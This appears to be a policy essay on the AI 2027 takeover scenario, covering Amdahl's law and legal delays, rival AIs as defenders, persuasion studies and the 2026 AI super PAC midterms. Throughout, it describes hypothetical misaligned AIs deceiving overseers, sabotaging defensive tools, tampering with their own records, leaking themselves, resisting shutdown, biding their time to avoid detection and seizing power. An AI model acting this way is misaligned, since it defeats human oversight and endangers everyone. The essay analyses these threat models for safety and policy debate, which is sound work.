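In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The remaining part soon dominates. His observation became a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can go faster, and s is how many times faster it goes.

If a major rule would normally take 24 months, including four months for the two 60-day waits, then p, the share of the time that AI can shorten, is 20/24, or about 0.83. If AI makes everything except the waiting 100 times faster, the 20 months of work shrink to 0.2 months, or six days. The rule would then take 4.2 months, a speed-up of about 5.7 times. An infinitely fast AI would save only six more days.

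Cancelling the comment period would save far more time. The rule would then take 2.2 months, or six days if the other wait were cancelled too. Once the AI works 100 times faster than people, it gains more from one official who can waive a wait than from working any faster.

These figures are illustrative, and they overstate how much time the AI could save because they treat everything except the waiting as work it can accelerate. Persuaded officials still have to read and sign documents. Pahlka describes federal software projects that need approval from several layers of management, any one of which can stop them. If a rule needed twelve signatures, one after another, and each official took two working days, the signatures alone would take about five weeks, several times longer than the AI's six days of work.

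### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

The best-known use of this argument against the AI 2027 scenario is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) by Steve Newman, a software engineer, which is about AI research rather than institutions. As Newman reads the scenario, its forecasters think that people without AI help would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, and that AI will cut this to a few years by speeding up research, eventually by as much as 2,000 times. Newman objected that speed-ups this large require almost every part of the process to go faster. If AI gave little help with activities that make up just 1% of the work, research could go at most 100 times faster.

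Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the forecast already allows for this. It defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the best human researcher's whole job faster and more cheaply, so no tasks are left for slower humans. He accepted that a shortage of computing power could still hold research back, but said that anyone arguing this must refer to the shortage directly, and that "there has to be no way to route around this". The AI Futures Project endorsed his reply.

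Newman largely conceded in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He wrote that he had misunderstood how much the forecast's milestones covered, and he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each one. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, because a factor of 2,000 leaves no room for even very minor problems.

Only part of Greenblatt's reply applies to institutions. An AI that can do everything a researcher does leaves no research for humans, but the law reserves some institutional steps for particular people, however capable the alternatives are. For example, an AI that knows everything a senator knows still can't cast the senator's vote. Greenblatt's demand that critics name a bottleneck with no way around it does apply very well to institutions, and it is hard to meet. "Bureaucracy" is too vague, and a 60-day waiting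 period, though specific, doesn't qualify if somebody can waive it.

### Persuading someone to waive the wait

A 60-day wait would remain even if every official were persuaded, unless one of them had the power to cancel it. An American agency can skip the comment period and the waits that follow it if it finds "good cause", meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish this finding with a brief explanation. Courts have called the exception "essentially an emergency procedure", according to Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. But a court reviews the finding only after the agency has acted, and only if somebody sues.

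For most of the past decade, agencies used these shortcuts sparingly on important rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 128 that agencies issued without first publishing a proposal. Fifty-five of the 128 were responses to Covid-19. In years without a pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten such rules a year.

Hart-Curran and Kranz describe much freer use since then. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of final rules skipped the usual process between late January and July 2025. That figure covers both major and minor rules, so it can't be compared with GAO's. Individual cases show the change more clearly. In March 2025 the health department withdrew a 1971 promise to take comments on rules about grants and benefits even though the law doesn't require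 it to. President Trump claimed in an order that no comment period was necessary to loosen limits on showerheads, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025).

An AI company might not need to claim good cause. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, lifts the 30-day wait for any rule that "relieves a restriction", and it lifts the comment requirement for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. The special economic zones in AI 2027 might fit both exceptions, because they are meant to relieve restrictions for a military build-up.

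The 60-day wait for major rules would still apply, but a willing Congress can end it early. If either chamber votes down a proposal to reject a rule, the rule can take effect at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2015). Agencies also don't always observe the wait. GAO found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued under President Biden were set to take effect too early, and the agencies claimed no exception. For 43 of them, the delay was shorter than 30 days.

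Judges can strike down a rule if officials skipped a required step in making it. On 6 February 2026 the Justice Department changed the procedure for immigration appeals without first taking public comments, claiming among other things that the change involved foreign affairs. A federal court said this reasoning would cover practically any immigration rule, and struck down the parts it thought needed comment. The government had appealed by 8 May. Even a rule that is struck down like this stays in force for a while, and Hart-Curran and Kranz warn that it can have real effects in that time. For example, if a rule exempted a factory from planning law, builders could finish the foundations while it was in force.

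### Emergencies and special zones

A President can act without rulemaking by signing an executive order. *The 30-Day problem*, an article by Enow, an Oxford student, reports that a Pentagon directive in January 2026 required new AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their release. Orders work best on delays that the executive created itself, but they may not fully remove even those. Months after the directive, Pentagon staff still complained that the department's own AI platform was far slower to work with than a private subscription.

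Declaring a national emergency gives a President additional powers that Congress has written into more than a hundred laws. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the President can veto that vote, so in practice ending it takes two thirds of both houses. The courts are a stronger check when they move quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June that he had no power to do so.

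When legislators share the sense of emergency, they can pass even very large measures within days.

| Measure | Crisis | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | Attacks of 11 September | Final bill introduced 23 October 2001, signed 26 October |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (US) | Financial crisis | Treasury's request 20 September 2008, signed 3 October |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | Covid-19 | Introduced 19 March 2020, law on 25 March |
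| CARES Act (US) | Covid-19 | Introduced 19 March 2020, signed 27 March |
| Regulation to cut gas demand (EU) | Loss of Russian gas | Proposed 20 July 2022, adopted 5 August |

The CARES Act also removed later delays by requiring the Small Business Administration to issue the rules for its emergency loans without the usual notice, according to GAO. The EU acted in 16 days by using an emergency treaty article that leaves the European Parliament out of the decision. The American bank rescue of 2008 took 13 days partly because of disagreement, since the House voted down the first version.

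All five measures followed events that anyone could see. An AI would have to cause similar alarm with intelligence reports and forecasts, as Agent-5 does when it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. That might persuade generals and ministers with access to the same reports. It would probably be harder to get hundreds of legislators to act within a week on evidence they couldn't check, although this section assumes that the AI has done so.

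Special zones go further, because they suspend many rules at once and for good. The United States already has a similar arrangement for border barriers. In 2005 Congress allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive any law that would delay their construction. The secretary alone decides, and opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds and within 60 days. Several secretaries have waived dozens of environmental and other laws this way. A single paragraph in a bill could give an official the same power for robot factories, and the AI would then need to keep only that official on its side.

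### What nobody can waive

| Delay | Who can shorten or waive it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period and waiting periods for a US rule | The agency, for good cause, or Congress | A possible lawsuit afterwards |
| White House review of a rule | The President | Nothing |
| Senate approval of a treaty | The President, by making an executive agreement instead | The next President can usually withdraw from it |
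| Court proceedings | The judges and the parties | Time to hear the case |
| Terms of office of the President and Congress | Nobody, without a constitutional amendment | The full term, unless the person resigns, dies or is removed |
| State approval of a constitutional amendment | Nobody | 38 states have to meet and vote |
| Clinical trials | The regulator, by accepting less evidence | The time patients take to respond |
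| Construction | Officials can waive permits | The building work |

Most legal delays fail Greenblatt's test because somebody has the power to set them aside. Constitutional delays pass it, but a misaligned AI that already had the support of everyone in office would rarely need to change the Constitution or hold an early election. The delays most likely to matter are therefore those from biology and construction.

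Clinical trials take years because researchers have to wait and see what a drug does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives one to four years as the usual length of the last and largest stage of testing. During the pandemic, Pfizer and BioNTech started that stage for their Covid-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020 and received emergency authorisation on 11 December. The FDA reviewed the application in three weeks, compared with about ten months for a standard review. But it still required a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, and those data would have taken two months to collect however urgent the need or willing the officials.

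The AI Futures Project accepts a limit of this kind, since drug approval is still slow in 2028 in its scenario. But Agent-5 can take over without new medicines as long as it has factories, and the project's assumptions about factories are much bolder. In the scenario, special economic zones start around the middle of 2028 and produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

Willow Run, the bomber plant Ford built in Michigan for the Second World War, shows how fast a factory can be built and increase its output when the government wants it urgently and money is not a constraint. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, finished its first complete bomber there in the autumn of 1942 and reached a rate of about one an hour in 1944. Modern projects vary widely. xAI says it got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory building, while the chip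 maker TSMC needed more than three years to build its first plant in Arizona and start production.

Agent-5 would have better designs than Ford and would supervise every worker through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Even so, the AI Futures Project estimates that the zones' economy would take about a year to double without outside supplies, and somewhat less with them. If the zones took as long as Ford's Willow Run plant to reach full output, they would reach it around mid-2031, about a year after the AI releases its biological weapons in the scenario.

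## What happens when the AI's opponents use AI too?

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to this imbalance in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He pointed out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world that could do that would presumably have better defences too, and he thinks the story changes a great deal once the AIs' opponents also have powerful AI.

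Buterin proposes defending people against superpersuasion with AI that runs on their own devices and works only for them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. A superhuman persuader would then have to get past "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". He also hopes people will get their information from a wider range of sources, which would make it harder for one AI to dominate.

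Buterin admits that it would be very difficult to equip everybody in the few years the scenario covers. But he argues that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to equip decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and some company employees. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. If Agent-5 gave the Oversight Committee a data centre inspection plan that left out surprise visits, a member's own AI could point out the gap.

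### Who would build the loyal AI?

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the web forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. His main objection is that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain thinks it has. DeepCent's AIs might be able to compete with OpenBrain's, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust an analyser made by DeepCent. Academics or small companies might work out how to build a trustworthy AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 could be holding them back with regulation and distractions.

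Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that AIs would also build the defensive tools. In the scenario, the best AIs are all allied with each other, so they could fail to produce any tool that threatened their plans, or produce a bad one. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help much, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson, who studies fast AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, thought people might notice this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted such evidence would persuade enough people. By comparison, he said, outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would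 stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and the company has probably adopted none of them, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions.

The two came closer to agreeing when Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, asked how many people inside OpenBrain would be suspicious. He thought that if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted defences, the company's pressure would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had been imagining, in which leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees did not.

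Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested that whether people can tell if an AI is loyal matters more than whether they can build a loyal one in 2028. A superhuman AI that had learned to read the goals of other models would need to hide the method from its makers for a long time. Lifland thinks a true superintelligence could probably do this, but that an AI only somewhat better than people might struggle.

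### How far behind is too far?

Kokotajlo also fears that AIs defending humanity would lose if they were six months behind the misaligned ones. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay that company by more than three months.

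Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because it would take years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He therefore thinks one company with a trustworthy AI could do a lot of good even if the others failed, and he sees this as a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project.

The two positions fit different stages of the story. In AI 2027, copies of Agent-4 think so fast that their group does a year of work every week. Six months would give them about 26 years of thinking, an enormous lead in designing weapons or planning a political strategy, though a shortage of computing power would limit what they could do with it. Robot factories take time to build even with perfect designs, so a government that got a trustworthy AI six months late might still be able to stop the construction. But that AI would arrive too late to affect the Oversight Committee's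 vote, which is over in an afternoon.

A weaker AI might still be good enough to argue the other side. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 percentage points in persuasive effect. If this held for much stronger systems, an opponent using last year's model could argue almost as well as one using this year's. But the older model might be much worse at noticing what a more capable AI had left out.

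### Would several misaligned AIs work together?

Finnveden warned that several superintelligent AIs, if all were misaligned, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead, since it would take only one AI to inform on all the others. People could also back their promises with laws and courts, whereas an AI planning to break the law would have trouble getting its co-conspirators to trust it.

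Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to offer an AI a large share of the future's resources in a way it could believe. He also thinks that at some level of AI capability, people would be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, because it could betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

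Kokotajlo challenged Buterin and Davidson to write their own versions of the scenario, and predicted that they would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools and when. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by a different author, three American companies are within a month of each other at the start of 2027. One of them, Elaris Labs, has a largely trustworthy model called Elara-3.

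When OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to everything that looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned and the country has Elara-3 to fall back on.

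Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it forms an alliance with China's leading AI, Deep-1. It then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. The two misaligned AIs have the advantage in propaganda because they are willing to lie and break the law. Elara-3 eventually overtakes them because the US government gives it most of OpenBrain's computing power. The AIs then make a deal to avoid war, under which humanity keeps the Earth and the two misaligned AIs get three quarters of the rest of the universe.

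This is a much better result than extinction, but it depends on favourable assumptions. The author made alignment slightly easier than in AI 2027 and the government somewhat more competent, and he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario is most useful for showing each side's advantages. A trustworthy AI can make its case truthfully and usually has human support, while a misaligned one can act without asking permission and cause harm wherever attack is easier than defence.

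### When would the two sides cancel out?

Opponents can offset the other side's AI with their own only if they have access to a model of similar ability and it reaches about as many of the people who matter to the decision. They also need good reason to trust the model and enough warning to use it before the decision.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect access to become more important. They warn that contests now decided by reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. Equal access would still not be enough if one side reached more people. The net shift in national opinion is roughly the difference between what the two sides achieve:

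net shift = (share reached by A × A's effect) − (share reached by B × B's effect)

Suppose a misaligned AI talks to 30% of adults, its opponents' AI talks to 20%, and each shifts the people it talks to by 12.9 percentage points. The misaligned AI moves the national average by 3.9 points and its opponents' AI moves it back by 2.6, leaving a net shift of about 1.3 points in the misaligned AI's favour.

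| Misaligned AI reaches | Opponents reach | Opponents' persuaders | Net shift towards the AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nobody | None | 3.9 |
| 30% | 20% | AI (12.9 pp each) | 1.3 |
| 30% | 30% | AI (12.9 pp each) | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | Humans (7.3 pp each) | 1.7 |
| 30% | 53% | Humans (7.3 pp each) | 0 |

The last two rows use the average effect of the human persuaders in the same experiments. Opponents who relied on human persuaders would have to talk to more than half of all adults to cancel out an AI that had reached 30% of them.

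The difference in reach could be far larger among officials. They consult Agent-5 for hours a day, so an opposing AI that got half an hour a week would be at a huge disadvantage even if it argued just as well. Buterin's plan works only if officials use their second AI regularly, even when the first has given them no reason for doubt.

### Do people change their minds back?

The calculation assumes that one side's effect subtracts from the other's, and research on competing political messages partly supports this. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people different mixtures of arguments about urban growth and a hate group's right to hold a rally. Equally strong arguments for both sides tended to cancel out. A strong argument generally beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often.

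Timing also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman spread the competing messages over days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the issue when they first heard about it were more likely to stick with the first message. An AI adviser that officials consult every day is well placed to give them both the first message and the latest one.

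AI can also weaken false beliefs. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down by about as much two months later. This effect lasted better than the effects on policy opinions in Hackenburg's experiments, perhaps because conspiracy theories contain factual claims that evidence can refute.

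AI can use the same ability to promote conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and people rated the model more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs.

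This supports Buterin's view, provided that corrections reach the people who need them. A loyal AI could probably repair much of the damage, but in the experiment the researchers made sure that everyone who needed a correction got one. On LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions they developed with a chatbot's help, and why nobody had built it beforehand. The experiments suggest that the technology wasn't the main obstacle. Somebody has to provide such a tool, and the person who needs it has to use it.

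Officials might do better still if they could watch two AIs argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave human judges questions about a story they hadn't read. Two copies of a model argued for different answers, quoting passages that the judges knew were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making both debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) used human debaters in a similar task. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

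These results are encouraging for a committee that has to decide whether to believe Agent-5. But the debaters were evenly matched, each question had a right answer, and the text contained the evidence. A committee would have to choose between forecasts about China that nobody could check, and one debater might be much more capable than the other. In the rival-AI scenario, Agent-4 exploits this weakness by tampering with the records before the tests begin.

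### Would it help to know that a machine was talking?

Governments could require AI to identify itself so that people are on their guard. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether such labels work in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this, even though nearly everyone believed the labels.

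A label might have more effect if it showed who paid for the message or what the AI was trying to achieve. Labels are also far from universal. About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and not all of these require a disclaimer, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

Software that detects AI-written text would help when senders hide that they used AI. A detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. But in the 2025 paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the leading commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. Newer models and deliberate disguise could reduce that accuracy. Detectors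 also have less text to analyze in short passages, and many letters to officials are short.

Many agencies need to know whether a real person sent a comment, and even an accurate detector of AI text can't establish that. It can't distinguish an invented constituent from a real one who asked a chatbot to improve a letter, which California's new law allows. And if real people had written all 20,000 emails in the South Coast air quality case, a detector with a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged 200 of them.

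Identity checks try to establish who sent a message. South Coast staff tried this after the event by contacting people, and got five replies. In a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials", Steven Adler and colleagues proposed digital certificates that would prove someone is a real person without revealing which one. An AI could then no longer invent a thousand citizens by itself, though it could still pay or persuade real people to lend it their certificates. Issuers would also have to verify each person before granting a certificate. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated identity documents and faces to get past this kind of verification.

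Labels, detectors and identity checks would make astroturfing harder, but they would not affect Agent-5's influence on officials, who know they are talking to an AI.

### The 2026 midterms as a test with humans

Two super PAC networks with similar budgets fought over AI policy before the American elections of November 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

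| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races still undecided) | 10 of 17 |

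The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and Public First supplied its own spending figure. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total for AI super PACs of $79 million, counting only House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future's success rate is high mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

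The two networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and City & State (2026) puts his total outside support at around $18 million, including money from a group funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire. Bores lost 39% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

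The side that spent about twice as much lost, but that doesn't prove that attacks work better than support, because eight candidates were on the ballot and nobody knows how Bores would have done without any of the money. The industry didn't clearly win either. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them (Fortune, 2026).

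The general election is even harder to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, which suggests that their party mattered more than their position on AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next day. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from one cryptocurrency campaign in Ohio, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

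One party also used AI much more than the other. Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told NHPR that the advertisements had not been decisive, partly because many were absurd. One showed Democrats plotting inside a Trojan horse. The advertisements were videos rather than conversations, and there was no comparison group to show how the candidates would have done without them.

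The campaign did show that trying to buy influence can provoke organised opposition. After the attack on Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. By election day, two thirds of voters were telling pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, who then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

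However, opponents can respond this way only if they can see the campaign and have time to organise. Leading the Future launched openly in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Public First followed months later, still well before the June primary. A misaligned AI would not announce its campaign. In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 in October 2027, and the committee votes soon afterwards. Opponents who already had money, a trustworthy model and access to the committee might make a difference in that time, but a new organisation probably could not.

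Losing close races also does less harm to a group that wants to stop a bill than to one that wants to pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators can therefore block stricter federal rules by refusing to let them go to a vote. But Leading the Future also needs 60 votes for the federal law it wants, which would override state rules.

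## Does friction slow a misaligned AI or the people trying to stop it?

Slow institutions hinder whoever needs them to act, as the Senate's 60-vote rule shows. So to judge whether friction would hinder a misaligned AI, we need to know which decisions in the AI 2027 scenario the AI needed someone to make, and which it only needed people to delay.

### What happens if nobody decides?

The table lists the main decisions in the race ending, as the AI Futures Project describes them. "Permission to continue" means the AI gets what it wants if nobody acts. A "new act" is something somebody has to order, sign or build.

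| When | Decision | Who decides | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 despite the leaked memo | Oversight Committee | Permission to continue |
| November 2027 | Put Agent-5 to work inside OpenBrain | OpenBrain | New act |
| November 2027 | Give Agent-5 more autonomy | Oversight Committee | New act |
| November 2027 | Turn down China's offer of a pause treaty | The President | Permission to continue |
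| December 2027 | Give senior officials access to Agent-5 | OpenBrain and the administration | New act (secure systems for classified work) |
| 2028 | Release Agent-5 to the public | OpenBrain | New act |
| 2028 | Deploy Agent-5 across the armed forces | Military leaders | New act (military deployment) |
| 2028 | Set up special economic zones | The US and Chinese governments | New act (waivers) |
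| 2029 | Replace Agent-5 with Consensus-1 | The US and Chinese governments | New act (international agreement) |
| Late 2029 | Open zones around the world | Many governments | New act (waivers) |
| Early 2030 | Let the robot economy into areas where people live | Governments | New act (permits) |

Only two of the eleven decisions require nothing but inaction, which seems to support Romero, though both come in autumn 2027, just after the leak, when the AI is most exposed. The AI Futures Project doesn't say what a 5–5 tie on the committee would have meant, but Agent-4 was already running, so a tie would probably have kept it running. A member who asked for more evidence or another meeting would have been helping Agent-4 without meaning to, just as delay helps lobbyists who defend the status quo.

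Every decision in the table from December 2027 onwards is a new act, so slow institutions ought to hinder the AI. But by then officials are starting to rely on Agent-5 for advice about those decisions. Three of the nine new acts also need nobody outside OpenBrain and its Oversight Committee, so public institutions can't slow those three unless a law already gives them a say.

The AI's opponents also have to take new actions, which friction can slow. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in outside researchers. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that this is possible because the companies'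 leaders cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments for their computing power. The project therefore removed friction for the humans as well as for the AI. A single company that went to court, as Anthropic did over its blacklisting, might have delayed the plan for months.

### An AI that can afford to wait

Slow permits might be only a nuisance to Agent-5, which cares more about reliability than speed. The AI Futures Project explains in another footnote that if Agent-5 started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, whereas a reckless move might let humans stop it for good. Consensus-1 is just as patient, waiting so long to attack that most people conclude the problem of making AI safe has been solved.

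If this is right, delay harms the AI only when people use the time to detect what is wrong and correct it. Suppose they have the same chance, h, of doing so each month. The chance that they have caught the AI within t months is then:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If people have a 1% chance of catching a misaligned AI each month, a two-year delay gives them a 21% chance of catching it. At 5% a month, the chance rises to 71%. If nobody is looking, or nobody knows what to look for, it stays at zero however long the delay lasts.

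The monthly chance of catching the AI would probably fall, because in the scenario people grow more confident with every week that passes without an AI disaster. If the chance started at 5% a month and halved every three months, even an endless delay would give people only about a 26% chance of catching the AI.

Agent-5 can also use the delay to prepare. By mid-2028 its copies think about 200 times as fast as people, so an eight-week wait for a committee gives it the equivalent of roughly 30 years of thinking. It gets none of that time if it is switched off during the wait, a difference that an official calendar may not show.

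Not every misaligned AI could be so patient. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a model that waited for a better opportunity would usually be replaced before it came. Agent-4 avoids this by designing its own successor. An AI may also have to hurry because a rival with different goals might take over first. An AI under this pressure would have to take bigger risks, and a delay that hardly affects Agent-5 might lead such an AI to make a mistake that exposes it.

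### What could people do with the time?

Kokotajlo expects that making a superintelligent AI safe will take far more than a few months. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he said researchers will probably have to stop and reassess several times, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. If humans did all the research themselves, he thinks even a decade would probably not be enough.

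He also gives the best reason to doubt that time alone will help. An AI that realised it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers can fix the failures they see, but they would get no warning of this one.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses the extra time to investigate Agent-4. It brings in several dozen outside specialists, which quintuples its expertise in AI safety. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can't agree on a detailed story, so their lies contradict each other. This helps the researchers work out what Agent-4 has been hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The investigation takes weeks, and it succeeds because the researchers stopped the copies from coordinating, which a longer wait alone would not have done.

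A delay would also let rival developers catch up, so a government would have a second system to check the first. It would give testers time to fix the main weakness of current exercises, which is that models can recognise them as tests.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) suggests that mistakes may not come to light by themselves. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitised, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu's explanation is that efficient offices absorb errors internally, so outsiders never hear about them, but the data also fit the possibility that such states have fewer failures. If Niu is right, a well-run government that had adopted Agent-5 could go for years without a scandal alerting anyone.

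Niu shows how this can happen with an example from Tang dynasty China. After a rebellion, the emperors found the civil service too slow and had palace eunuchs carry military orders instead. This removed friction, but it also let the eunuchs decide which reports reached the emperor first, and in time they had more power than the chancellor. Niu recommends putting some friction back as "auditable friction", including a pause before an approval so that somebody can check what evidence the AI selected and left out.

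### Would a backlash delay the AI's arrival?

A delay would be most useful before a misaligned AI existed. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that AI development regulates itself somewhat as the body regulates its temperature, with resistance growing as progress speeds up. Companies that suddenly have to serve huge numbers of customers become larger and less inventive. Chips that run popular products aren't available for developing new ones, and companies can't quickly get more chips because factories and power plants take years to build.

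Leicht's third brake is public backlash, which he expects to be fiercer when change is faster. He compares weaving, where machines arrived suddenly and workers rose up violently, with farming, which mechanised slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs. He thinks it very unlikely that a President who had promised to protect jobs would ignore mass unemployment caused by AI. If one did, a rival candidate or a state government would gain support by promising to act.

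The AI Futures Project replies that the public would see too little of the decisive year to react in time. In its round-up of reactions, it stood by a prediction that AI that is good at hacking would lead only 4% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. One reason was that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret. Another was that it is hard for any issue to score highly in this poll, since climate change had scored just 1% the month before.

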